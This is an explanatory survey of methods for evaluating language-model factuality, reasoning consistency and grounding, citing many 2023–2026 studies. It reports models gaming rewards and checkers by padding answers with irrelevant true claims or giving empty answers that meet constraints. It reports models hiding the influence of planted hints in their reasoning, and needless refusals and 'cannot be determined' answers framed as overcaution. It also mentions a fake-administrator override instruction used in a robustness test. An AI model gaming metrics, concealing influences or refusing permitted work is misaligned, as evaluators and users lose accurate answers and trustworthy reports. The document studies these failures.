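VeriScore counts a true claim even if it is irrelevant to the question. A model trained with FactGRPO was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil type, and listed some famous designers. The reply earned 0.93 for factuality during training, out of a maximum just below 1. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple and earned 0.84.

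FactGRPO's main reward is S ÷ (1 + T), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims, so a model can raise its reward by padding an answer with supported claims. An answer with one claim, which is supported, gets 0.5, and an answer with nine claims, all supported, gets 0.9. The reward also includes a relevance term, which adds at most 0.1. Amatya and colleagues trained the model with and without this term and found no measurable difference.

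They describe the padding as reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit a flaw in how it is scored. The evidence for that is mixed. Irrelevant but supported claims appeared in 36% of this model's biographies, the bottom of the 36% to 46% range for methods that produced long answers. The reward clearly fails to discourage padding, but the training may not have caused it.

Repetition works the same way. VeriScore counted "was a community leader" twice for one woman because the model had written it twice with slightly different grammar. TriQua merges repeated information before calculating a score.

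FAITH failed in the opposite direction. It was trained on short questions with short answers, and the average length of its biographies fell from 274 words to 3. These biographies contained an average of 0.4 supported claims, but their precision of 37% was the highest of any model. F1@K penalises such short answers, giving FAITH a score of about 0.04, compared with 0.37 for the untrained model. It does not penalise padding, which raises both precision and recall at K.

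Evaluators can ask a judge model to remove irrelevant claims first, as SAFE did, but the audit suggests that such a filter is too strict. The judge was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, which supports the objection raised in the VeriScore paper. Reporting scores with and without the filter gives a range, and reporting the number of claims per answer shows whether a model has become unusually brief or long-winded.

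### Claims with citations

Most prompts for long answers concern well-documented subjects, and current models do well on them. On LongFact, the prompt set published with SAFE, only about 1% of the claims made by the best GPT-5 models are false, even without web search. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) was designed as a harder test, with 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and every prompt includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

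For the first three subjects, the judge checks five claims from each answer. The cited source has to exist and contain what the model attributes to it; otherwise, the claim counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the statement that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists, but it requires answers that do not change over time.

SAFE would struggle with such cases because it reads only the short extracts that a search engine displays. Fan and colleagues' judge downloads whole pages and PDFs, and keeps searching until it has enough evidence or has searched for five rounds. Two postgraduates spent around ten hours labelling about 120 claims from ten answers on research papers. The new judge agreed with them on whether the source contained the claim 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. The difference is about seven claims,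 so it is at best weak evidence that the new judge is better.

Programming answers rarely cite sources. There the judge looks for packages and functions that do not exist, and one invention is enough to fail the whole answer. The table gives the hallucination rates, in per cent, of two models with and without web search:

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | With search |
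|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research papers | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Web search lowered the rate in six of the eight comparisons and halved the average for Opus 4.5. The rate rose in the other two comparisons, by 2.1 and 3.3 points, but these increases are small enough to be chance, given at most 1,500 claims per subject and 600 programming answers. Search seems to help a great deal with research papers and medical guidelines, while its effect on the other two subjects seems to depend on the model.

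Search mainly solves the problem of invented sources. On research papers, it cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. But 51.6% of the claims still included content that the source did not support, down from 73.8%. Fan and colleagues think this is partly because the models could find PDFs but not open them, so the models may have cited papers after seeing little more than a summary. Opus 4.5 had a lower share of claims with unsupported content, at 29.5%, possibly because it cited more encyclopedias and fewer papers.

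The 60% hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 is not the share of its writing that was false, because it includes true statements with the wrong citation, and a model without web access has to cite from memory. The averages also combine a share of claims with a share of whole answers. Both models have since been superseded, so the absolute figures are of little use for judging current products.

A model could lower its rate on this test by leaving its doubtful statements uncited, because the judge extracts only claims that come with a citation. Fan and colleagues do not calculate recall, and argue that checking the same number of claims from each answer makes models comparable. This stops long answers from dominating the average, but a model that makes only a few safe claims would still do well.

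Errors became more common as conversations went on in the three subjects with citations. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers, as the model built on its own mistakes. In programming the error rate fell, probably because users' follow-up questions were narrower. More reasoning had mixed effects. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's error rate dropped from 46.4% without reasoning to 25.7% at the highest setting, but the medium setting (33.5%) was worse than the low one (28.8%). Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% on every setting.

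### Checking claims without a source

When evaluators have no suitable source, for instance because the documents are confidential, they can ask the model the same question several more times and see whether each claim comes up again. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions of this method. In the simplest, an entailment model estimates the probability that each new answer implies the claim, and the claim's score is the average of these estimates.

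This simple version performed as well as or better than more complicated ones, such as turning each claim into a question for the model to answer. Scoring claims also generally worked better than scoring whole sentences. If only one in five repeated answers to the paracetamol question said that 4 g is ten tablets, the low score would flag the error without any medical source. But a model that has learned a falsehood may repeat it every time, and the falsehood will then get a high score.

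## Reasoning consistency

Evaluators can often score consistency without an answer key. If a model allows the paracetamol user six tablets in one reply and ten in the next, at least one reply is wrong. Consistency covers three qualities that need separate tests. Stability means giving the same answer when a question is repeated or reworded. Logical consistency means that the answers to different questions can all be true together. The third quality is that the steps within a single answer support its conclusion.

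### Measuring stability

Suppose an evaluator asks one question in ten wordings and gets answer A seven times, B twice and C once. The majority share, the share of answers that match the most common one, is 0.7. Pairwise agreement is the chance that two answers picked at random match. Ten answers form 45 pairs. The seven As form 21 matching pairs and the two Bs form one, so agreement is 22/45, or 0.49. If the other three answers had all been B, the majority share would still be 0.7, but agreement would rise to 24/45, or 0.53. Neither measure depends on whether the correct answer is A, B or C.

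With an answer key, evaluators can also measure how often a model is right on every try. If a model has a 90% chance of being right on each try and the tries are independent, it is right on all of eight tries only 43% of the time (0.9 to the power of 8). Real tries are rarely independent. A model that always answers 90% of the prompts correctly and always fails on the rest has the same average, but it is right on all eight tries for 90% of the prompts. The average doesn't show this difference, which matters to someone who asks the same kind of question every day.

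Evaluators first have to decide which answers count as the same. For the paracetamol user, "two tablets three times a day" and "one tablet every four hours, up to six a day" are different schedules, but both stay within her doctor's limit and follow NHS dosing advice. A scorer who compares schedules will call the model inconsistent, but one who compares daily totals will not. It makes sense to score stability only on what the prompt determines, which here is the limit of six tablets.

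Some questions have more than one acceptable answer, so it isn't an error for a model to suggest a different birthday present each time. If the user doesn't mention the tablet strength, "six tablets" and "three tablets" can both be right, the first for 500 mg tablets and the second for 1 g tablets. An answer that hides its assumption is at fault, so the scorer should check whether each answer states the assumption or asks for the missing detail.

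Lower variation is not always an improvement. Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, gave models decisions that a student might face, including ethical conflicts and the sharing of scarce resources. They told the models to separate facts, assumptions and emotional signals before deciding. In newer models, the rate of reversed decisions fell from 0.385 to 0.069. Lee and Park do not claim that the decisions improved, and reversing a decision in an ethical conflict may be reasonable.

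### C3 and the effect of an irrelevant sentence

A test that only rewords prompts also doesn't show whether the new wording changed the model's answer or the answer would have changed anyway. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, distinguish these cases with a measure called Cross-Contextual Consistency, or C3. They leave the question unchanged and add a sentence before it that is on the same topic but has no bearing on the answer. For example, before a question asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they add that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career.

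The model answers the original question 30 times and the altered versions 30 times. A program measures the distance between the two sets of answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and C3 is 1 minus that distance. A high score means the extra sentences had little effect on the answers.

Wu and colleagues tested how well C3 predicts whether an answer is right. They compared it with three other signals: agreement among repeated answers to the same prompt, agreement across reworded prompts, and the model's stated confidence. The table gives the probability that a correct answer scores higher than an incorrect one, averaged over 16 models. Guessing would give 0.50.

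| Benchmark | C3 | Same prompt repeated | Prompt reworded | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| FActScore (biographies) | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| SimpleQA Verified (short facts) | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| MMLU statistics (school level) | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

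C3 came first on every benchmark, though often by a small margin. Rewording the prompt did worse than repeating it, which Wu and colleagues attribute partly to paraphrases that changed the meaning. The models' stated confidence was almost useless. On SimpleQA Verified, it differed from their accuracy by 78 percentage points on average, compared with 17 for C3.

Ten of the study's 26 models took only the statistics test, some because their long reasoning made them too expensive to run on every test. The 16 that took all six tests include GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1, which are well behind today's models. For several models, neither C3 nor repetition did much better than chance on the statistics test. C3 also compares only the overall mix of answers with and without the extra sentence, so a model that guesses at random both times could get a high score.

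The method also relies on the added sentences being neutral. Wu and colleagues checked this on the statistics questions and found that the sentences did not change the total number of correct answers. However, the total could stay the same even if some sentences helped the model and others misled it.

A high C3 also doesn't guarantee that an answer is true. Wu and colleagues sorted the questions into four groups by accuracy and C3. One group contains questions that models tend to get wrong in the same way whatever comes first, which they interpret as shared misconceptions. The groups are split at the median accuracy and median C3, so half of the questions will count as inconsistent however stable the models become. The groups can help an evaluator find unusual questions, but their sizes don't show how many questions models answer reliably.

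### What became of GSM-Symbolic

The best-known argument that unstable answers reveal a lack of genuine reasoning came from GSM-Symbolic in 2024. Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 grade-school maths problems from a public test called GSM8K and made 50 new versions of each by changing the names and numbers. Accuracy fell on the new versions across 25 models. In a harder variant, accuracy fell by up to 65% when a problem included a single clause that looked relevant but wasn't.

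In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the main test on 20 of those models, using a statistical method that does not treat 50 versions of one problem as 50 independent problems. Performance changed significantly in only eight models. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and when they allowed for this, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight.

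The reanalysis weakens the general conclusion, since trouble with large numbers is a failure of arithmetic and not necessarily of reasoning. For one small model, phi-2, the drop disappeared when the model wrote a program to do the calculation. The reanalysis does not prove that the other models were unaffected, however, because small drops are hard to detect with only 100 original problems. It also leaves out the irrelevant clauses, which had produced the largest drops.

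None of these models is recent. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested four others on the same 100 problems, from Microsoft's small phi4-mini to OpenAI's o4-mini. Golsefid altered each problem with increasing severity, for example by adding more spelling errors or more irrelevant text. Her "collapse point" is the mildest level at which a model's accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the unaltered problems. For a model that starts at 95%, this is the first level at which it scores below 76%.

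The stronger models performed well despite new wording, typing errors and changes in formatting. All four performed far worse when the problem came with conflicting instructions, which ranged from a mild suggestion to a fake administrator's order to override the task. Golsefid counts only the original answer as correct, but a model that follows the added instruction may still have interpreted the problem correctly. The test therefore partly measures which instruction a model follows.

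All four also did badly when a problem rested on an impossible premise. They computed an answer instead of pointing out the impossibility, which is a clearer fault. In an equivalent problem about paracetamol, a user might say that her doctor set a limit of 3 g a day and told her to take eight 500 mg tablets. The model should point out that eight tablets contain 4 g. The models were much better at noticing missing information, so evaluators need to test the two skills separately.

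*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence for stronger models. It scrambles the text of problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. Some versions reverse every word, others alternate the words of two problems, and the prompt always explains how to undo the change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected. Five models with downloadable weights did worse, and the most fragile lost 54% of its accuracy on average.

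Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the scrambled prompts, and because the score is the share of correct final answers, each refusal counts as a wrong answer. The scrambled prompts are stranger than anything in GSM-Symbolic, but they keep the original numbers, so a model that had memorised a solution might still benefit. Even so, the 2024 claim that small changes to the text make language models fail does not hold for the leading models of 2026.

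### Answers that contradict each other

Stability tests compare a model's answers to the same question. Evaluators look for contradictions by asking several questions whose answers constrain one another. A model contradicts itself if, for example, it answers "yes" to both "Are ten tablets a day safe?" and "Are ten tablets a day unsafe?"

*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) writes such rules as logical formulas. Negation consistency requires that exactly one of a statement and its negation be true. Under transitivity, a model that accepts that a golden retriever is a dog and that every dog is a mammal must also accept that a golden retriever is a mammal. For the paracetamol user, the inference might be from "co-codamol contains paracetamol" and "do not add another medicine that contains paracetamol" to "do not add co-codamol".

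The negation rule is harder to satisfy by chance than the transitivity rule. A model that answers yes or no at random breaks the negation rule half the time, because two of the four possible pairs of answers to a statement and its negation are inconsistent. It breaks transitivity only one time in eight, because "yes, yes, no" is the only inconsistent combination of answers to three linked statements. A model that always answers "no" never breaks transitivity. Evaluators therefore get a more meaningful transitivity score if they count only the cases in which the model accepted both premises.

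Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 base questions and four logical reformulations of each for *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*. One base question is whether cats are mammals. Its double negation is whether it is not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals, and the answer is still "yes". A single negation reverses the answer. Another reformulation, the contrapositive, turns "if it is raining, the ground is wet" into "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining".

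GPT-5.4 mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly, but it got all five versions of a question right only 60.3% of the time. A change to the passive voice caused almost no trouble. Contrapositives were much harder, and the model answered both the base question and the contrapositive correctly in only 72.4% of cases. The older o4-mini, which OpenAI designed for reasoning, got all five versions right for 96.9% of the questions.

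Gu and Chen call this measure "family consistency", but it also depends on accuracy. A model that gave the wrong answer to the base question and the matching wrong answer to every reformulation would be logically consistent but still fail. To measure consistency alone, evaluators have to compare the model's answers with one another instead of with the answer key.

More reasoning had mixed effects. At the highest setting, GPT-5.4 mini improved from 60.3% to 85.4%. The larger GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6% overall because a rise from 50% to 94% on questions with several negations was cancelled out by a fall from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some". It had started to answer "cannot be determined", which it did on 119 of 250 questions, and all of these answers were marked wrong under the answer key.

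Gu and Chen interpret this as excessive caution, but some of the answers might be defensible, since logicians disagree about such questions. In modern logic, "all unicorns have horns" can be true even though there are no unicorns, so it does not imply that some unicorns have horns. Gu and Chen reviewed the questions by hand but did not measure whether independent reviewers agreed on the answers, which would have helped to show whether the models' answers were defensible.

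A model can also be too stable, repeating its answer when the question has changed enough to need a different one. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) pairs each question with an edited version whose answer should change, such as asking for the capital of Spain and then asking what is *not* the capital of Spain. Eight models repeated their correct answer to the original question in 37% to 71% of cases, including 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. The six open models were more likely to repeat an answer when they had been more confident of it originally.

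Few people would ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a model might answer as if the "not" were a typing error, so the percentages are a poor measure of how often models miss a negation in ordinary use. The paracetamol prompts would be a better test if they asked which of several medicines the user can take and then which she cannot, because people ask both questions.

### Models that mark their own answers

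Many systems now have a model review its own work. This helps only if the model applies the same standard when writing and when reviewing. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tests this with ten models and 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule or a heart attack. The test prompts a model to produce something with a required property, then asks the same model in a separate prompt whether the result has that property. The score is the share of cases in which the answer is yes.

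The suite has 12 tests in three groups. In some, the model edits a multiple-choice question so that a different option is correct, then tries to answer it. In others, it writes examples of a concept or lists its properties, then checks them. In the remaining tests, which concern reasoning, the model may have to give a correct answer with a wrong explanation, such as that two plus two is 4 "because adding two and two gives five", and then judge whether the answer is right and the reasoning wrong. A reviewer that looks only at the final answer would miss the error in the explanation.

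Mancoridis and Hitzig adjust the scores for chance, so that 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect agreement:

adjusted score = (agreement rate − chance rate) ÷ (1 − chance rate)

For right answers with wrong reasons, the average score was 0.58, which corresponds to 79% agreement on a yes-or-no question where chance is 50%. For right answers with incomplete reasons, the average was −0.08, or 46% agreement. The models could not reliably recognise that the reasons were incomplete, even though they had just been told to leave a gap in them.

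Disagreement can mean either that the model failed to write a flawed explanation or that it wrote one and then missed the flaw. High scores are also ambiguous. In the tests of reasons and concepts, "yes" is always the consistent reply, so a model that agrees with everything would score 1. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that separating this tendency from consistency needs more work. Adding questions to which the consistent reply is "no", such as whether the flawed explanation is sound, would be one remedy.

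They also examined whether consistent models are safer, using clinical cases paired with mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy on a test of medical knowledge. The evidence is limited. It comes from ten models and depends heavily on the test of incomplete reasons, and within any one model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept. The result is still a good reason not to choose a medical assistant by its consistency score.

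### Finding the first wrong step

To check whether an answer's reasoning supports its conclusion, a scorer reads the steps in order and stops at the first mistake. Here is the calculation from the paracetamol answer, with one more step added:

| Step | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 1. Adults can take up to 4 g in 24 hours | Correct |
| 2. Each tablet contains 500 mg | Correct |
| 3. So the limit is ten tablets | First wrong step |
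| 4. That makes five doses of two tablets | Follows from step 3, but the total is too high |

Scorers can reasonably disagree about step 4. A scorer who gives credit for correct work on a wrong number would accept it, making 75% of the steps correct. A stricter scorer would reject it, making the score 50%. Both would identify step 3 as the first wrong step, so the location of the first error is a more robust measure than the percentage of correct steps. Developers can also use it to find what to fix. The consistency check does not detect that step 1 uses the wrong limit for this user, which is a matter of contextual alignment.

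Benchmarks with labelled steps test how well a model or program can do this checking. ProcessBench (2024) contains solutions to maths problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions, in which people have marked the first wrong step or confirmed that there is none. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the benchmark's F1 score, which combines the share of flawed solutions in which the checker finds the first wrong step with the share of correct solutions that it passes, using the same formula as token F1. A checker that approves everything gets 0. A checker that finds the first wrong step in half of the flawed solutions and passes 90% of the correct ones gets 0.64.

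Small general-purpose models are poor at finding the step where a solution goes wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested two of them on ProcessBench solutions that all contained a mistake. They located the mistake in 52% and 49% of the school exercises, but in only 33% and 32% of the hardest problems. Guessing from position alone would locate about 22% of the mistakes in those hardest problems. These figures cover only flawed solutions, so they are not comparable with F1 scores.

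Specialised checkers do better, at least on familiar kinds of problem. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) report an F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score steps, which they describe as the state of the art. They built a harder test from 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, mostly to recent olympiad problems requiring open-ended answers such as proofs. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. The same checker scored 37.3 on this test. GPT-5 scored highest of the 29 checkers, at 69.7, although it had written some of the solutions.

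The weak checkers, such as Llama 3.3 70B, which scored only 2.5, failed mainly by accepting nearly every step. As with lenient claim verifiers, this inflates the scores of the models under test, especially those of strong models, whose mistakes are harder to spot. All of these checkers have successors, so their scores are more useful for comparing easy and hard material than for measuring what checkers can do now.

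Checkers can also be too strict. In *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, the checker Med-PRM-Reward caught 83.8% of the wrong steps but often rejected correct ones. Its overall score, which gives equal weight to recognising wrong and correct steps, was only 56.1%, so the first figure alone overstates its reliability.

A checker's score also depends on how steps are counted. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests checkers on models that use software tools, reports both the share of all steps labelled correctly and the share of cases in which the checker finds the first error. Suppose a ten-step task goes wrong at step 3 and every later step is wrong too. A checker that marks only steps 4 to 10 as wrong labels 90% of the steps correctly but misses the step that caused the failure.

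### When the stated reasons are not the real ones

A sequence of steps can be correct and still misrepresent how the model arrived at its answer. Suppose the paracetamol user had written, "I think it's ten tablets, is that right?" A model might say ten because she did, then produce a calculation to match. A step checker would catch the false arithmetic, but it would find no error if her suggestion had been right.

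Researchers call a model's reasoning faithful if it reflects what influenced the answer, which is a different sense of the word from faithfulness to a supplied document. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert could change a model's choice without appearing in its explanation (recounted in *Lie to Me*, Young, 2026). In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether the final answer changed, and found that the effect varied greatly between tasks.

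Inserting mistakes into a model's reasoning remains a useful test. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) reports that a mathematical error in the intermediate steps lowered accuracy by 18% on average. The drop was only 7% for GPT-5.2 and larger for smaller models. When the final answer stays right, the model may have corrected the error, or it may have made little use of the steps. Evaluators have to read the rest of the reasoning to find out which.

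Most recent studies give the model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in metadata. If the hint changes the model's answer, the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

Young extended this test to 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did. For user suggestions that had changed the answer, the rate of acknowledgment in the reasoning was 53.9% across the models.

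What counts as an acknowledgment is partly a matter of judgment. Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints in the form of a user's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than expected by chance. A ten-point difference between two studies may therefore come from the classifier, so the 2025 figures are not directly comparable with Young's.

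The rate of acknowledgment also depends on which text the evaluators read. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' working notes, the text that a reasoning model produces before its answer, but in only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that a final answer is a summary and omits most of the notes. Either way, a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

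These experiments are possible because the researchers planted the influence and know what the explanation should mention. With an ordinary prompt, nobody knows this. Evaluators can still score whether the steps are correct and support the conclusion, but a high score doesn't show that those steps produced the answer. If they suspect a particular influence, such as a user's guess at the number of tablets, they can run the prompt with and without it. A change in the answers reveals the influence even if the model never mentions it.

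## Contextual alignment

The 4 g limit in the paracetamol answer is correct in general but wrong for a user whose doctor has set a limit of 3 g. A scorer has to compare the answer with its context to catch this error. Evaluators mostly run separate tests of whether an answer fits supplied documents, instructions, earlier turns of the conversation and the user's circumstances.

### Supplied documents

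The basic test of grounding is to check whether the supplied text supports each sentence of an answer. Evaluators can then report the share of supported sentences, or pass an answer only if every sentence is supported. The second rule is much stricter for long answers, because a single unsupported sentence fails the whole answer.

FACTS Grounding v2, one of Google's FACTS benchmarks, uses the strict rule. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words) from a field such as finance, law or medicine. It also contains a request that needs a long answer and an instruction to use only the document. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each pass an answer only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support. The initial score is the average of the two judges' pass rates.

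A model could pass this check with an answer that contains almost no information. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and is told only that it "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The company's report supports that sentence, but the user already knew that much. The judges therefore also decide whether each answer addresses the request. An answer that doesn't address it counts as inaccurate, even if it is fully grounded.

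In the results from December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). The margin of error was about 2 points. Newer models did not always do better, as GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, almost 20 points less than GPT-5. Two of the top three models were also the judges. Cheng and colleagues used judges from two companies because models tend to favour their own answers, but each judge still supplied half of its own score.

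The judges also make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues tested them on 320 answers that people had labelled, and the published error rates imply the following counts:

| Judge | Ungrounded answers caught | Grounded answers wrongly rejected | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 | 42 of 252 | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 | 69 of 252 | 72% |

A judge that approved everything would have agreed with people 79% of the time, more often than either of these judges, without detecting any unsupported claims. At these error rates, a model whose answers were all grounded would score only about 78%. The leader's 74.2% is therefore poor evidence that a quarter of its answers contain unsupported claims. The 78% is a rough estimate because the error rates probably differ between models.

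### Documents that contradict what a model has learned

A model's answer can match a document even if the model didn't use it, because the model may have learned the same fact in training. Evaluators can rule this out by changing the fact in the document. For example, if they change the time between doses in a leaflet from four hours to six, a model instructed to use only the leaflet should answer six.

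*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* includes 791 questions that each come with an original text and an altered one that contradicts the real world. Gemma-4-31B answered 85% of them correctly with the original text and 42% with the altered one. Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning mode on, which did best of the 39 models on the altered texts, fell from 90% to 54%. Refusals explain only a small part of the drop. Gemma declined 13% of the questions with altered texts and got 45% wrong, presumably often by giving the real-world fact.

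### The same question with and without the answer

In the main test in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, published in October 2026, a model gets each question twice, each time with a different text. One text contains the answer, and the model should give it. The other is almost identical, but the researchers have removed, blurred or replaced the key information, so the model should say "I don't know". The test has 3,344 such pairs, including pairs made from the altered texts.

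The table gives results for five of the 39 models, in per cent, averaged over the test's four parts. (The study counts a model with and without its reasoning mode as two.)

| Model | Correct when the text has the answer | Declines when it does not | Both, for the same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 78.4 | 82.7 | 64.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 76.5 | 77.0 | 57.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72.8 | 67.4 | 49.5 |
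| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning on | 81.4 | 43.4 | 33.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 37.9 | 87.8 | 32.4 |

Of the 39 models, Qwen3.6-27B scores highest in the first column and Olmo-3-7B scores highest in the second. An evaluator who ran only one half of the test would have picked one of these two, although each handled both cases correctly for only about a third of the questions. Most of the models answered without evidence more often than they declined needlessly. The researchers suggest that one cause may be training that rewards only correct answers, as Kalai and colleagues argued about benchmarks.

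A training experiment in the same study shows why the answerable and unanswerable halves of a test need the same questions. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on simple questions whose text contained the answer and on multi-step questions whose text did not. The model then answered 91.6% of the answerable simple questions correctly and declined 96.7% of the unanswerable multi-step ones, but it also declined 95.6% of the multi-step questions whose text did contain the answer. It had apparently learned to recognise a type of question instead of checking whether the text answered it. A test that took its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources could miss this failure.

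All the models in the study have downloadable weights and at most 70 billion parameters, so the figures do not cover the leading commercial models. Some of the answers given without evidence were correct because the model had learned the fact in training. Within most model families, these correct answers became more common as size increased. They might satisfy a user who only wanted the fact, but the prompts had told the model to rely on the text alone.

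### Instructions that a program can check

Some instructions are so precise that a simple program can check whether a model has followed them. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) collected 25 types of these instructions, such as a word limit, a ban on commas or a fixed closing phrase. Their test, IFEval, has 541 prompts, each containing one or more of these instructions.

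IFEval's two main scores are the share of instructions that a model follows and the share of prompts in which it follows all of them. GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the instructions but followed every instruction in only 76.9% of the prompts. The gap grows with the number of instructions per prompt. If a model follows each instruction 90% of the time and its failures are independent, it follows all three in a prompt 73% of the time (0.9 to the power of 3) and all ten only 35% of the time. The share of prompts matters more to someone whose software breaks when any instruction fails, while the share of instructions is more useful for finding which types of instruction cause trouble.

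A program can fail an answer that follows the instruction. For example, if a prompt asks for an email ending with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, an exact comparison fails because of the formatting marks. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a loose score, which removes formatting marks, the first line, the last line or any combination of these, and passes an answer if any version complies. This raised the share of prompts GPT-4 passed to 79.3%. The loose score can also pass answers that should fail, for instance when removing the first line brings an overlong answer under its word limit.

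By 2025, models with only two billion parameters were scoring above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types of constraint. Their replacement, IFBench, takes 300 prompts from real users and adds constraints of 58 new types, such as writing two statements for every question. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the gap between the two benchmarks to overfitting, but they also chose the new constraints to be challenging, so some of the gap is probably due to IFBench being harder.

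### Full marks for an empty answer

The programs that score IFEval and IFBench check whether an answer meets the constraint, but not whether it addresses the request. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* that leading models could get full credit for answers with almost no content. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a substantial explanation, which three judge models rated at 9.33 out of 10 on average. When the researchers required the answer to contain exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". IFBench gave this reply full credit, while the judges rated it at 2.00.

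Among the leading models in the study, those with higher IFBench scores tended to write worse answers to the underlying requests. Some loss of quality is unavoidable, because the judges rated each answer against the request alone and some constraints leave little room for a good answer. But the same models wrote high-quality answers without the constraints, and quality fell most for the models with the highest IFBench scores. This matters when comparing models, because Artificial Analysis measures instruction following only by whether answers meet IFBench's constraints.

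Training on the same checks can make the problem worse. In five setups, Yoon and colleagues rewarded small models for meeting such constraints. On average, the models met a larger share of constraints on IFBench, up from 27.0% to 44.9%, but the quality rating fell from 4.5 to 3.0.

One remedy is to score the content alongside the form. In *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), models write a document on a given topic. Most tasks include an outline and attach each constraint to one section, for example that it be in German, use the word "tournament" three times and cover the origins of an ice hockey championship. Programs check the formal constraints and a judge model checks the content, so a document that has the right format but says nothing scores close to zero. Other tasks have no outline, and each constraint applies to the whole text, as in IFEval. The table shows average scores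 out of 1:

| Model | Constraints on single sections | Constraints on the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

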